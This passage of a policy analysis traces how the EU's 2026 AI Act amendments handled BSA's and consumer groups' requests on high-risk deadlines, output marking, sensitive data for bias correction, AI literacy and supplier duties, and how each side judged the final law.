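By April the two sides disagreed about when the transparency requirements should apply. BEUC accepted Parliament's date of November 2026, while the joint statement asked for August 2027, nine months later. BEUC doesn't estimate how much harm unmarked AI-generated content would do in those months. The benefit of earlier marking is also uncertain, because a machine-readable mark helps a viewer only if the website or app showing the content reads the mark and displays a label.

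Under the Commission's timetable, new systems had to start marking their output six months before older ones. Researchers could have used those six months to check whether platforms labelled more content from the new systems than from the older ones, and whether fewer people mistook it for real. Providers could also have published how long the retrofitting took, which would have shown whether they needed three months or twelve.

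### Special-category data

Both sides want companies to find and correct bias, but they disagree about when companies should be allowed to use sensitive data to do it. BSA praised extending this permission to all AI systems. The argument for it is that software can discriminate even if the Act doesn't classify it as high-risk.

The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some bias correction needs sensitive data. They wanted two limits in addition to the proposal's own safeguards:

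- **Strict necessity.** The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data only where "strictly necessary", and the proposal weakened this to "necessary". The authorities wanted the stricter wording back, as Inside Privacy reports. Roughly, a company would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, not just that the data would be useful.
- **Serious harm.** EDPB and EDPS wanted the law to specify the situations in which companies could use the data, and to limit them to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects.

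For example, a bank that checks whether its software wrongly rejects loan applications from an ethnic minority would have a good case under the second limit, but a shop that checks whether its music recommendations suit every ethnic group equally well probably would not.

BEUC objected that companies would decide, with no independent check, whether other data was good enough. It warned that companies would be tempted to reuse the data they had collected, for instance to train their models. It also argued that when cloud providers and subcontractors were involved, nobody could easily verify that the data had stayed where it should. BEUC wanted legislators to reject the change or limit it to exceptional, clearly defined cases.

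Law enforcement authorities, as well as companies, could have relied on the permission to detect and correct bias, as the Commission confirmed in answers to member states published by the Council of the EU.

BEUC's concern about reuse is reasonable, but its evidence that companies can do without sensitive data is weak. It says research has shown that other methods work, but the example it cites is a paper on explainable AI in algorithmic trading, a very different problem from detecting ethnic bias in a hiring tool. A better test would audit the same systems twice, once with real sensitive data and once with synthetic or anonymised data. If both audits found the same bias, companies would rarely need the real data, but if the second missed much of it, a strict rule would leave some discrimination undetected.

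The two limits look like a sensible compromise because they would reduce the risk of misuse without ruling out the most important audits. The Council of the EU moved in the same direction in the draft that member states discussed in February, which allowed the processing only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary".

### AI literacy

BSA's public summaries of its January and April papers don't mention AI literacy, so the dispute here is between the critics and other industry groups. KIBV supported replacing what it called a "blanket" duty on companies with a proportionate policy mandate, as did the telecoms associations. The Council reasoned similarly in its draft that one rule didn't suit every company and that the duty particularly burdened smaller ones.

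BEUC argued that changing "ensure" to "encourage" would make the duty almost impossible to enforce and weaken consumers' claims for compensation. It was most worried about companies that buy off-the-shelf AI software and have nobody who understands its risks. It also rejected the argument that the duty was useless because no authority had enforced it, noting that many authorities were still being set up. The EDPB and EDPS wanted any new duty on governments to complement the companies' own duty, not replace it.

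Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to shift at least some of the responsibility to governments and the Commission, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted it to stay mainly with companies, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Estonia suggested that governments help companies, especially smaller ones, meet this responsibility.

The projected saving is large, about half of the total, unlike the saving from registration. But it covers only what companies would no longer have to spend, not the cost of any mistakes that untrained staff make. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so the Commission could have looked for early evidence by comparing companies that had trained their staff with those that had not. If training made no difference to how often staff misused AI or missed its errors, the case for keeping the duty would be much weaker.

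## What the final law gave BSA and how each side judged it

The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its position on 26 March with 569 votes in favour, Pinsent Masons reported. By then they agreed on much of the text, including fixed dates for the high-risk duties, a simpler register and a return to the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data. They were further apart on AI literacy, which the Council wanted to leave to governments and the Commission, while Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies, according to Lewis Silkin.

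Annex I was the hardest part to agree on. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over it delayed an agreement expected in late April. Niestadt dates the deal to 7 May, although Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) dates the talks to 6 May. The member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were originally due to begin.

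### BSA's requests and the result

The table compares the law with what BSA sought, either alone or in the joint statement of 10 April.

| Subject | What BSA sought | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | Fixed dates (joint) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I | Granted |
| Machine-readable marking, existing systems | 12 months' grace (joint) | 4 months | Partly granted |
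| Machine-readable marking, new systems | 12 months' grace (joint) | No grace period | Refused |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and certain text | Grace period (joint) | No grace period | Refused |
| Registration of exempted systems | Remove (joint) | Kept, with a shorter form | Refused |
| AI literacy | No request in BSA's public summaries | Companies must support literacy but needn't guarantee a level | No request to judge |
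| Special-category data | Wider use to correct bias (alone) | All AI systems and models, where strictly necessary | Partly granted |
| Annex I | Move all of Section A to Section B (joint) | Only machinery moves | Partly granted |
| Monitoring after sale | More flexibility (alone) | Guidance and a voluntary template | Granted |
| Value chain | No additional duties (alone) | More detailed duties for suppliers | Refused |
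| GPAI models | Capability test (alone) | No change | Refused |

BSA did best on the high-risk dates. The law also keeps the exemption for older systems and ties it to the new dates, as the Commission had proposed. But the wording is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. The preamble says later units stay exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", while Article 111 ends the exemption only after "significant changes". The article is binding and the preamble isn't, but the law doesn't define a significant change. BSA had asked for a narrow definition of the closely related term "substantial modification" but didn't get one.

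BSA and its co-signatories asked for a grace period on marking twice as long as the one the Commission proposed, but the final law set one only two-thirds as long as the Commission's. Parliament had wanted three months and the Council six, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The final law kept the register in the shorter form that Parliament and the Council had both wanted, without the provider's reasons or the countries of sale. Providers must still state which of the Act's exemption conditions they rely on. A journalist could find out that a company believes its CV-sorting tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not the company's reasons for believing so.

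The new rule requires companies to "take measures to support" AI literacy. This is weaker than the original duty to "ensure" that staff understand AI, but stronger than the Commission's plan to "encourage" it. A&O Shearman calls the rule an obligation of means, under which, roughly speaking, an authority judges a company by its efforts rather than by how much its staff end up knowing.

The final law included the wider permission to use special-category data that BSA had praised in November, but set tighter limits on it. Outside the existing rules for providers of high-risk systems, companies may use such data only to deal with bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also record why no other data would do. This is fairly close to what the data protection authorities had requested.

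### Products, suppliers and enforcement

The final law exempts machinery only partially. It moves machinery to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, but the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots will mainly have one law to follow instead of two, but won't necessarily have fewer safety requirements.

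Morgan Lewis notes that medical devices didn't get the same treatment, despite heavy lobbying. They and the other products remaining in Section A may still get some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and which of the Act's duties can be limited as a result. For example, if it finds that medical device law already covers risk management, a manufacturer might not also have to meet the AI Act's risk management requirements. How close this comes to BSA's original request depends on what the Commission finds.

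The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", the kind of AI that can make a product high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that schedules lifts to shorten waiting times wouldn't count unless its failure could endanger someone. BSA had argued in July 2025 that intended purpose should decide whether a system is high-risk, so it got part of what it wanted, though mostly for physical products. The law doesn't make human oversight a reason to classify software as lower-risk, a change that would have mattered more to a company selling hiring tools.

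The final law includes new value-chain duties that BSA opposed, but they add less than they appear to, because the original Act already required the first provider of a system to help a company that turned it into a high-risk one. Parliament and the Council specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. They also added AI models to the list of supplies that need a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system, and made breaches of these duties subject to fines.

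If a company adapts a BSA member's general office assistant to rank job applicants, the member would have to help the company comply, unless it had clearly stated that the assistant was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably add such a statement to their terms. They would still need a separate written agreement where their model or tool goes into a high-risk system.

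Several BSA members that build products on their own models will also deal with a stronger AI Office. The Office can inspect business premises, order access to AI systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. On 9 April, BSA (2026) had complained about a separate draft regulation on AI Act evaluations and proceedings, which would have allowed access to source code and model weights, and even employee-level access. It wanted "robust procedural safeguards". The final law attaches some safeguards to the Office's new powers, including a right to see preliminary findings and review by the EU's Court of Justice.

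BSA supported the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers tools made for that purpose. It also covers general image generators if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and their providers haven't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

### When two text assistants must mark their output

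The effect of the marking rules is easiest to see with two products. Suppose one company launches a text-generating assistant on 15 June 2026, and a competitor launches a similar one on 15 September. Article 50(2) would have required them to mark their output in machine-readable form from these dates:

| Version of the rules | June assistant | September assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
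| Commission's proposal | 2 February 2027 | 15 September 2026 |
| Joint statement | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Final law | 2 December 2026 | 15 September 2026 |

The joint statement doesn't say whether the 12 months for a new system would run from August 2026 or from the system's launch. The table assumes August 2026. If the period ran from launch, the September assistant would have had until 15 September 2027.

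Under the final law, the newer product had to comply 11 weeks before the older one. That order makes some sense, because marking is easier to add before release than afterwards. But the official help arrived late for both. The code of practice came out on 10 June and the guidelines on 20 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). After the guidelines came out, the September developer had eight weeks until its launch and the June developer had 19 weeks until its deadline.

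This supports the joint statement's argument that new systems needed time too, but not that everyone needed a full year. If the September developer had received the same 19 weeks, it would have had to start marking on 2 December, the same day as its competitor. Setting that date for both old and new systems would have addressed most of the complaint, with much less harm to the public than waiting until August 2027.

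The grace period did not cover people who publish text the assistant writes. Since 2 August 2026, a website that uses the June assistant to write about matters of public interest, with no human review or editorial responsibility, has had to disclose that the text is AI-generated.

### BSA's verdict on the agreement

On the day of the deal, BSA said in *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026) that it was disappointed. Valembois praised the Commission for its "short, targeted proposal" but said the agreement "dilutes or reverses many of those measures". In his view, the only true simplification measures left were the extra time for high-risk systems and the exemption for machinery.

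The complaint about dilution is accurate. Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's plan to end registration of exempted systems, shortened the grace period for marking, kept a literacy duty on companies and restored the stricter test for sensitive data. They also made suppliers' duties more detailed, which the Commission hadn't proposed.

BSA's count of two is harder to defend. BSA had endorsed more flexible monitoring, and the law allows it, although the Commission's guidance isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component and lets somewhat larger companies use the simpler documentation that small ones already had. The limit for the simpler documentation is 750 employees, so most of BSA's well-known members are far too big to benefit, which may be why BSA left it out.

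The two measures BSA did count may not be simplifications either. A delay gives companies more time to write the same documents. The machinery change removes an overlap, but the Commission has to recreate the AI requirements in another law. By a strict definition of simplification, then, BSA's list wrongly includes the delay and omits smaller changes that do reduce paperwork.

BSA has a better case if the law is judged by how much money it saves. Making the AI literacy duty non-binding accounted for about half of the savings the Commission expected from its proposal, and the new timetable accounted for most of the rest. Companies still have a literacy duty, though a weaker one, so some of that saving is lost, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. The delay is therefore probably the largest saving in the final law, roughly as Valembois said.

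### How others judged the law

Some critics, like BSA, thought the law did too little. Legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had already argued that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. BSA, however, counted the delay as one of the two real simplifications, while Raposo saw it as a sign that legislators had avoided the problem.

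Morgan Lewis similarly advised companies, in less critical terms, to treat the amendments mainly as more time to comply and not as a material relaxation of their duties. Parliament presented that continuity as a strength, saying in its press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), that the measures would support companies while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach.

Consumer and civil rights groups got only some of what they had asked for. The 40 organisations behind the Amnesty International letter failed to persuade legislators to reject the AI Omnibus. BEUC also failed to stop the delay or the longer exemption for older systems. It did better on the details. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) asked for transparency duties to apply by November 2026, and the last of them began on 2 December. The register and the strict test for sensitive data survived.

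The fixed dates also give BEUC the unconditional delay it preferred. BEUC's demand that the delay be non-renewable is harder to guarantee, since Parliament and the Council can amend the law again. Under the preamble, the Commission is to have standards, guidance and other support ready in time to avoid further delays. If the standards are still incomplete in mid-2027, companies will have the same argument for a postponement that they had in 2025.

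### BSA's position since the agreement

In BSA's May statement, Valembois said the EU should use the Digital Fitness Check to make its digital rules clearer and more proportionate. BSA's next statements on the AI Act were about how the Commission would interpret the law.

On 3 July BSA joined another industry statement, on the labelling duties. According to BSA's summary (BSA, 2026), the signatories welcomed the Commission's efforts to explain Article 50 but wanted clearer definitions, technically feasible requirements and a code of practice that stayed voluntary. The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July.

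On 23 July, the day before the amending law appeared in the Official Journal, BSA (2026) commented on the draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It warned that several provisions could widen the Act's scope and asked the Commission to preserve the Act's risk-based approach. BSA doesn't appear to have made any further public statement on the Act's timetable by early December 2026.

The guidelines on high-risk systems could matter more to BSA's members than the sixteen-month delay, which ends for everyone in December 2027. A company whose hiring software falls outside the high-risk category avoids most of the heavy duties for as long as that classification holds.
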